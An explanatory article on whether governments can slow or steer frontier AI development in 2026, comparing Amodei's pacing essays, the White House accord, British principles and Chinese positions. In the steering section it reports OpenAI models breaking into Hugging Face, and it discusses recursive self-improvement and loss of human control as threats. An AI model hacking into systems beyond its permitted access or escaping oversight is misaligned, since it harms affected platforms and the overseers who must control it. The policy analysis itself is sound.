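# Safe and appropriate pace in AI development: can governments slow or steer AI without losing competitiveness?

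## What setting a pace for AI development means

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most capable AI systems gain new abilities. For most of the field's history, nobody tried to set it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory announced such a pause. In autumn 2026 the idea returned with different backers, including the heads of companies the letter had addressed. Governments then had to consider whether they could slow or redirect AI development at all, and whether a country that did so would fall behind those that did not.

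### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments, whereas older systems each did one job. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers need a fixed threshold to regulate it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

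That threshold is an amount of compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. In training, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Governments also find compute the easiest ingredient to control, because advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of makers. American export controls on chips for China depend on this.

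Most American frontier developers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it or cut off a user who misuses it, so any rule about it has to take effect before release.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that companies were already using AI to build their next models. It used the term strictly, for the further possibility of AI doing this "without any human involvement", and called that outcome highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy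 Burnham*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the term more loosely for AI's growing part in building its successors, and judged that this was starting to happen across the industry. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore refer to either sense, but in the strict sense it was still a prospect at the end of November 2026.

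### September to December 2026

Amodei published that essay, a call to slow the rate at which AI models improve, on Saturday 12 September. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. The same month the King brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland to explore whether they could support common principles. On 22 September Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of safety promises.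 ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and doesn't imply abilities beyond those of humans, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*.) In November Amodei followed his first essay with an outline for legislation, and on 30 November Burnham proposed four British principles on human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. On 2 December senior Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Two days later the Ditchley Foundation, a British organiser of private policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of the King's September meeting.

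The speakers in Hong Kong were experts and advisers, although the headline of Kanchwala (2026), *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, calls them "leaders". Gao directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the state, so Gao's remarks are some evidence of official thinking, but they are not a government decision.

### Three quantities under one name

People use "pace" for at least three things, and a policy can move one of them while the others stay put.

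The rate of capability gain is how quickly new models become able to do what older ones could not. Amodei wants to lower this rate, but it has no agreed unit. Researchers track it with test scores, and others describe it by comparison. Amodei, for example, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies.

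Growth in training compute is the increase in computing power used to train successive models. An inspector can estimate it from chips and electricity use, which makes it attractive to regulators. But better training methods also increase capability, and the two effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute triples in a year while better methods double what each unit of compute achieves. The year's progress then equals what six times the compute would have achieved under the old methods. If a government froze compute at last year's level, the doubling from better methods would remain.

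The release lag is the time between finishing a model and letting customers use it. Suppose a law required outside testers to have each finished model for three months before anyone could sell it. A developer that finished one model on 1 January and the next on 1 July would release them on 1 April and 1 October. Customers would get each model three months after it was finished, but they would still get a new one every six months, and the improvement from one model to the next would be as large as before. The law would not affect training compute, and it need not reduce capability gain, because the developer's engineers could start using the January model immediately to help build the July one. But it would widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see.

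Delaying a model's release for testing can slow development indirectly. It postpones revenue, some of which pays for chips, and testers may find a fault that takes months to repair. Still, a government that wanted to slow capability gains would have to restrict the company's internal work, for example by barring engineers from using a new model in research until the tests were complete.

Delaying a model's release is easily confused with slowing AI development. In early September 2026, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. This lengthened the release lag for one model. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slower development, which would be a much larger step. Gibson treats both as part of one trend, and introduces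 Amodei's essay as a plea to slow the "rollout" of AI tools before quoting the sentence in which Amodei asks for slower improvement in the models themselves.

### Slowing and steering

Slowing AI development means reducing how fast AI capabilities improve, or stopping their improvement temporarily. Steering means changing what developers build and which safeguards they use, without setting a speed. As a rough test, a measure counts as steering if a developer could comply fully and still finish its next model on schedule.

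The White House accord passes that test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor to check it again, and a board committee to receive the reports. None of the four includes a date, a limit or a rate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed the accord seventeen days after publishing his essay calling for a slowdown. The two are consistent enough if one sees the accord as steering and the essay as a request for something more.

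Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that developers need both to steer in the right direction and to slow down enough to do it safely. He wants a law with five elements. Three of them concern steering, namely risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The other two concern slowing, through speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and through pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also treats speed limits and pacing separately. The distinction is reasonable, since a government might forbid one especially fast route to better models while leaving the general rate of development alone, or the reverse.

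Advocates of "pacing" also distinguish it from a pause. Amodei rejects a halt to training as infeasible and undesirable, and expects progress to feel fast even at the lower rate. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to fatalism within the industry. On this view, someone is bound to invent the technology, so an indefinite stop is impractical, and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to put safeguards in place first. On the definition above, a temporary pause and a lower rate are both forms of slowing. They differ in how much they require of a developer and in how easily outsiders can check compliance, which is easier with a complete stop.

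In practice, steering AI can also slow it. An audit takes time, and a developer that must repair every fault before training its next model will train it later. Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of overlap. They don't set a pace, but Amodei treats them as the way for one party to check that another is keeping any later agreement to slow down. In Hong Kong, by contrast, Gao Wen supported steering but expressly ruled out slowing. He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

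### Instruments, from weakest to strongest

Principles, voluntary commitments, national laws and treaties differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.

A principle states what people ought to value. It usually doesn't specify what would count as a breach, so the only penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. The Dumfries House Principles on AI, for example, call for "prudence at the frontier", but the Ditchley Foundation explains in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

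A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce. It is stronger than a principle because it is specific enough for critics to point to a failure, such as a company not hiring an outside auditor as promised. The White House accord is one example. Trump called it "morally binding" and mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

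A national law adds courts, regulators and fines, but it binds only companies that operate or sell in the country, so it doesn't affect foreign rivals that do neither. It can also remove rules. In the United States, a federal act may include "preemption", which stops states from passing their own laws on the same subject. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed.

A treaty binds the states that join it and, once they write it into domestic law, the companies in each of them. It ranks highest because only a treaty can oblige a rival state to hold back on the same terms, which coordinated restraint requires. But there is no world police force to enforce a treaty, and one without verification may restrain less in practice than a well-enforced national law. Governments can also make agreements much weaker than a treaty. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards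 a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but would not limit AI development.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes a British government plan to seek common safeguards through the G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated law at home, which is an unusual order for these instruments. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so unless the talks lead to a treaty, any agreement will be only as binding as a voluntary commitment, made by states instead of companies.

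### What a country could lose

Politicians who worry about competitiveness may mean commercial share, technical lead or military advantage. Commercial share is the portion of the world's AI revenue, customers and investment that goes to a country's companies. Technical lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capabilities. Military advantage is what a country's armed forces and intelligence services can do with AI that an adversary's cannot.

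A country can fall behind in one of these without falling behind in the others. The three-month testing law described earlier would reduce developers' sales and might send some customers abroad, but would leave the technical lead roughly where it was. A country can also have the best models while its armed forces are slow to adopt them. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is about technical lead and the power that comes with it. Martin's evidence about the pressure on companies is mostly commercial: Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, and forecasters expected AI investment to reach as much as 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027. When the sums are this large, losses at a few companies become a national concern.

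The argument that "we would fall behind" is much stronger for a company slowing down alone than for its country. If Anthropic alone held back, it could lose customers to OpenAI while the American lead over China hardly changed, because that lead depends on the best American model.

### Positions and disputed questions

There are four positions on these choices. Burnham and the supporters of the British principles would steer AI development, starting with national principles and working towards international agreement. Officials in Washington and advisers in Beijing each oppose slowing their own country's progress. Amodei would slow frontier AI development while keeping the American lead. Others want a verified international agreement to slow AI, so that no country has to rely on its rivals' good will. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an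 international slowdown agreement.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth running for earlier cures. A good deal of it turns on five questions that evidence can help to settle:

- Does a race punish the competitor that takes more care, and when does it fail to?
- Have voluntary commitments slowed any developer?
- How far apart are the United States and China, and how much of the gap would a delay use up?
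- Have countries with stricter rules lost competitiveness because of them?
- What did past attempts at restraint between rivals achieve, and what made some of them hold?

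## The case for steering AI through national principles

People who want to steer AI expect it to keep improving quickly, and they try to change the conditions under which companies build it. Publishing principles is the easiest way to begin, since a government can do it without a parliamentary vote or a treaty and then ask other countries to join. Four such texts appeared between September and December 2026: the British principles, the Dumfries House Principles, the White House accord, and a joint call by the leaders of twenty countries. Worries about speed motivated most of them, but the texts deal mainly with testing, disclosure and accountability.

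### The AI Security Institute's letter

The British principles followed a four-page letter of 29 November from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute. They forecast that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but called this forecast highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors also see serious weaknesses in today's safety techniques and wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that these would be enough for much more capable systems.

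The claim about evidence is the better argument for outside checks because it doesn't depend on the forecast. Even if progress were slower than the directors feared, companies would still be building more capable systems without knowing whether their safeguards would work.

Burnham went a little further than the directors. In the transcript from Byrne, the MP who was questioning him, the prime minister finishes quoting the letter and then says in his own words that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes that view to the institute.

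Burnham also had a more immediate worry, AI-assisted cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, and an attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The government suspected that AI tools had enabled that attack, though the investigation was still under way. Slowing the next generation of models would do little to stop such attacks, because the attackers already have their tools. Steering, through better defences and tighter control over who gets access, might help.

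### The four principles and the Manchester Compact

The Prime Minister's Office published the principles on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The first, control, means that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is transparency, with developers being open with governments and the public about risks and reporting incidents quickly. The third, independent verification, lets outside experts check whether developers are managing those risks. The fourth, AI for good, covers building AI for science and medicine and keeping it away from people who would misuse it.

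Burnham told the committee in person that the outside experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", a suggestion missing from the written version. An evaluator inside a company could examine models that the company uses in its own research but has not released. Burnham also wanted developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, that would rule out releasing a dangerous model with open weights, because its developer could not choose who downloaded it.

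The government's remedy does not fully match the problem it describes. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", and Burnham asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, how concerned they were about the pace of progress. Yet none of the four principles specifies a pace for AI development or a level of capability at which a developer should stop.

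Burnham hopes to fill in the details internationally by getting the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until that November, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami at which Britain takes over the presidency. Those standards could matter more than the principles, because they might turn "quick to report incidents" into a deadline in hours. They had apparently not appeared by 4 December, when LaCasse (2026) reviewed the newest British and American pledges in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* without mentioning them.

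The same announcement covers the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. The four principles place no comparable duty on a company that built an AI used in such an attack.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The King's meeting in September led to ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation developed in confidential discussions with the participants and published on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises most of them. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are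 highest, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology. Society should share the benefits and burdens fairly, and AI should create fulfilling work and widen access to education.

The foundation summarizes the principle most relevant to pace as "prudence at the frontier." Constantin paraphrases it as the view that caution at the frontier is common sense. Both versions give developers little guidance on what to do differently. A company could claim to be following the principle whether it added a month of tests or halted training.

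Other passages are graver. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes a reference to "potential existential risks" and a statement that humans must always be in control because the "stakes are ultimate". At the launch, some participants spoke about pace more directly than the principles do. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, said AI builders had a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", and Hassabis said, "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right."

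Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories". The Ditchley Foundation says people from those companies and Amazon "contributed to the development" of the principles, and its announcement names no signatories. ABC News and Constantin also describe joint drafting and don't mention signing. Osborne's statement begins "We welcome", which would be odd wording if Osborne's own company had just signed the document. The foundation is in the best position to know, so it is safer to say that the companies helped draft the principles and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly praised them.

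Whether companies sign the principles matters little. A signature would turn the principles into a voluntary commitment, and critics could accuse a company of breaking its word. But they would still need to point to a clear violation, and it is hard to say what conduct would be plainly imprudent.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has more operational detail. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the six companies promised controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into other systems. Among the accord's layers of control, the independent board committee is especially useful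 because bad news can reach it without going through the chief executive.

The accord lets the company decide what to do with bad news, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices how companies treat consumers. In early December the White House's AI task force added deadlines. LaCasse reports that companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. The deadlines don't affect when a company may train or release a model, and LaCasse could not establish what would happen to a company that missed them.

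The people involved disagree about whether the accord is a first step or the whole policy. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

### An official text that mentions pace

On 21 September the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. The countries include Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, China or Britain. The leaders wrote that scientists and executives were warning that "the pace of development could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", but they did not propose a pace themselves.

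The leaders proposed something close to a trigger, writing that UN member states should explore an international institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting where governments could agree to stop a training run, but it would not stop one automatically. The leaders also wanted companies' safety protocols to include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.

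Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute wanted more than the leaders' statement offered. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing but wrote that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. Four days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the statement by demanding an immediate limit on companies' use of recursive self-improvement.

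The four texts compare as follows. The entries for the Dumfries House Principles reflect the foundation's announcement and the press reports.

| Text | Speed | Trigger for stopping | Deadline | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British principles, 30 November | None | None; people can "step in", but no condition for doing so | None for developers; standards due before the Miami G20 | Independent experts, possibly inside the companies | None |
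| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | None reported; "prudence at the frontier" | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House accord, 29 September | None | None | None at signing; the task force later set 31 December and 31 January | Internal team, outside evaluators, board committee | None announced |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 21 September | None | Capability thresholds that would bring states together | None | Independent evaluators; possibly an international institution | None |

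The British government, the White House and the twenty countries agree more clearly on outside evaluation than on any other measure.

### What steering could achieve without a speed limit

The incidents of 2026 give supporters of disclosure and outside checks their best argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball and Basu both cite *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had dismissed them. According to Duball, the executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The staff who saw the problem had no colleague with the same access who was independent of those executives.

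Slower development would not have provided an outside check, and the executives could still have ignored the warnings. An embedded evaluator with a duty to report could have taken the concerns to the board or a regulator, and OpenAI might then have tested the model more carefully without delaying its release. But haste seems to have been part of the cause, so a slower pace might also have eased the pressure on the executives. The incident supports the case for outside checks but doesn't show that they would have been enough.

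Disclosure and testing need not take much time either. Engineers can write up an incident while training continues, and an evaluator inside the company can test a model during development. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, the institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. Three years later, its directors wrote that development was accelerating. Outside testing like Britain's therefore doesn't seem to slow frontier development, although a compulsory system with the power to delay a model could cause more delay. This record is weaker evidence that testing changes what companies build, because nobody can observe the models they would have built without it.

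Money is not much of an obstacle either. The British Budget put £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. By comparison, OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to Basu.

A further argument is that trust helps adoption. In describing its purpose, the AI Security Institute says the country must address the security risks of AI "to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." The link is plausible, since a hospital that can't judge a model itself may buy it if an independent body has tested it, and may stay away after a scandal. But the institute and Huang assert the link without measuring it, and people also adopt products they don't much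 trust.

If the link holds, it matters more to Britain than to the United States. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that Britain is not one of the two countries leading the world in AI. It therefore has little technical lead to lose, and much of what it can gain comes from using AI well in health care, public services and business. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. On that view, a country with competent institutions could gain more than one whose companies are a few months ahead. They also call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which supports steering in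 a broad sense but not any particular list of principles.

Steering also has a diplomatic advantage. Neither the United States nor China, both G20 members, has shown any willingness to accept a limit on the pace of AI development. But American companies have already promised the White House that outside evaluators will examine their models, and in Hong Kong, Gao Wen supported regulation to make AI trustworthy while ruling out a slowdown. Burnham can therefore ask both countries for something close to what prominent people in each already accept. The risk is that an agreement on these terms would mostly record what companies already planned to do.

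Finally, steering AI can help governments prepare to slow it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society might need "the option to buy time". They added that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Those tools would include ways for evaluators to know what companies are training and for governments to hear about incidents quickly. Someone who thinks a slowdown will prove unnecessary can still support building them. The AI Security Institute's uncertainty about how fast AI will start to improve itself is another reason to do so, because better information is worth having whether or not the answer is alarming.

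### The objection that a principle without a trigger binds nobody

A trigger is a condition that people agree on in advance, together with what must happen when it is met. Critics of principles point out that without a trigger, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, when it has the most to lose by stopping.

Suppose a company's newest model, working with almost no human direction, finds a much better way to train the next one, and the company wants to use the method at once. Under the British principles, the company should tell the government about the risk and let outside experts check its controls. The Dumfries House Principles would ask it to act prudently. Under the White House accord, its safety team, outside evaluators and board committee should all learn what has happened. If the institution the twenty leaders want existed, governments might meet. The company could do everything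 these texts ask without delaying its next training run.

Supporters of principles can reply that it is too early to fix a trigger because researchers have not settled how to define one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A government that guessed badly might halt harmless automation or miss the dangerous kind, and companies would learn to stay just below the threshold. That is a good reason to let evaluators study the companies before anyone writes a threshold into law, but a weaker reason to have no interim rule, since a government could require companies to notify it and wait for a short review even before the definition is settled.

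The harder problem for this position is that outside checks depend on the consent of the companies being checked. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. At the November hearing, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had also redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had sound security or commercial reasons for both decisions. But its chief executive is among the strongest advocates of embedded evaluators, and if such a company can decide what evaluators see and publish, a less willing one can too. Unless evaluators have a right of access, the principle of independent verification does not bind any company, even as a form of steering.

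After the Hugging Face breach, parliamentarians asked ministers whether they still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or were considering additional statutory requirements, in a letter published on the UK Parliament's committee website. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie notes that Burnham's party, Labour, committed in its 2024 manifesto to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and argues that it should now deliver it.

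The objection is therefore correct about the texts as they stood in early December 2026, none of which would require a developer to slow down or stop. It is a weaker objection to steering as a policy, because a government can add binding duties without setting the whole industry's pace. Britain could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to examine models in development, set a deadline for reporting incidents, as the cyber security bill does, and fine companies that refuse. The law would still apply only to companies that operate or sell in Britain, and a developer that disliked it could release its models there later or not at all. This is the practical reason for taking the principles to the G20, and it makes Burnham's plan depend heavily on what the US and Chinese governments will accept.

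## The case against slowing down, in Washington and in Beijing

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing both rejected a slower pace within two days of Amodei's first essay. President Trump said a slowdown would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, as Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026). The two objections are compatible because they concern different policies. Trump was objecting to American companies holding back while Chinese ones carried on, and Chinese critics were objecting to the limits on chip sales that Amodei wanted to keep during any slowdown.

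### The American argument

"Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September. He said the United States was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Two days later, Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both of these later remarks. Chen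 and Qi write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but they take the American statements from Reuters and Axios.

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. The country with the best AI will have the strongest economy and armed forces.
2. China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
3. So if the United States slows down, it hands China the lead.

This becomes a case against every slowdown only if the slowdown would last long enough to use up the American lead, and if losing the lead would be worse than whatever the slowdown might prevent. Trump addressed the second assumption by denying the danger. He called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over. Johnson and Bessent could not deny the danger, because Johnson wanted "guardrails" and Bessent wanted accountability. Johnson was also attacking a moratorium, which Amodei rejects too, and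 which would use up a lead faster than a lower rate of improvement would.

"Whoever wins" implies a finish line, and the argument for racing depends heavily on whether AI has one. If AI began building better AI by itself, a lead of a few months could become decisive, because the leader might pull further ahead every month. Without that, AI would be more like electricity, where a country gained more from wiring its factories than from having the newest generator slightly early. So the race matters most if AI can improve itself, which is also the scenario behind many of the warnings that Trump dismisses. Cyber warfare is a partial exception, because a few months' head start in finding software flaws is useful even if AI never improves itself.

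David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", had a different objection. He wrote that he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that they already had a selfish reason for caution, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. His position is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because a slowdown by every leading American company would have the same effect on the national lead whether it was voluntary or required by law.

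The administration restricted AI more than these statements suggest. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI. Trump later became more open to safeguards without changing his position on the speed of development. On 13 September he acknowledged that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, as PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), and about two weeks later he signed the White House accord.

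Some House Democrats disagreed with Trump and Johnson and wanted Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

### The Chinese argument

The fullest Chinese statement came on 2 December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Nearly everything known in English about the debate comes from one South China Morning Post report, which International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026), Kanchwala and Faisal all relay.

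Gao Wen said "Development is paramount" when objecting to restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another", as Faisal quotes him. But Gao would restrict systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A system that redesigned itself without human direction could well be one of these, so Gao's exception may overlap with the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants, though the two men still disagree about everything outside that exception.

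Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to powerful figures with vested interests setting the pace of AI development, and said that evidence and market forces should set it instead. Kanchwala reports that Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and offered civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with steady innovation. The comparison implies stricter regulation than it may seem to, because aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet. China's regulator was among the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. An AI regulator with equivalent powers could delay a model for months.

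Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, raised a difficulty for Gao's approach. Companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. A rule aimed only at dangerous systems works only if someone can recognise them in time. Otherwise, the choice is between restricting a wider class of systems as a precaution and finding out afterwards which ones were dangerous.

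In September, Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, said that Chinese laboratories could not yet see the risks that American ones were reporting and should therefore build faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Xu may be right that American companies can see risks that the companies behind them can't, but building faster is safe only if the dangers become visible before they do serious harm.

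Chinese officials focused on American motives. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while also wanting to deny it chips and widen the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports both remarks. A Global Times editorial used the phrase "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

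The essay's text partly supports the critics. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips, and he wanted any slowdown by democracies to preserve their lead. A Chinese official would be right to read this as a plan to keep China behind. But that does not make the safety concern a pretext, because someone who believes that powerful AI is dangerous, and more dangerous in an authoritarian state's hands, has reason to want both the slowdown and the lead.

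China's leaders describe their policy as development together with security. DigiChina's *Forum*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reports that President Xi Jinping called for both "prosperity" and "security". It also describes smaller sessions on how to govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. At a gathering in Hong Kong, Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, said that governance principles needed to become clear laws, responsibilities and working standards, according to 谢 (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua.

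### China's risk framework

In September 2026, within about a week of rejecting Amodei's plan, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), drawing on interviews in the Guardian, reports that the new edition covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement. American executives were citing much the same dangers. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

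The framework shows that a government can refuse to slow AI down and still take its risks seriously. It is less clear how much the framework restrains anyone. The first two editions, from 2024 and 2025, were guidance without penalties, so listing recursive self-improvement as a risk does not stop a laboratory from pursuing it. China does have binding rules in other areas, including a register of algorithms. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Chinese regulators have shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. She also warned that neither government appeared ready for a real loss of control.

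In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might lead AI to develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. But the warning makes it harder to argue that Beijing refuses to slow down because it is unaware of the danger.

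### Delay costs lives and growth

Other opponents of slowing down worry less about China than about delaying AI's benefits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI finds treatments, people whom those treatments would have saved will die during a delay.

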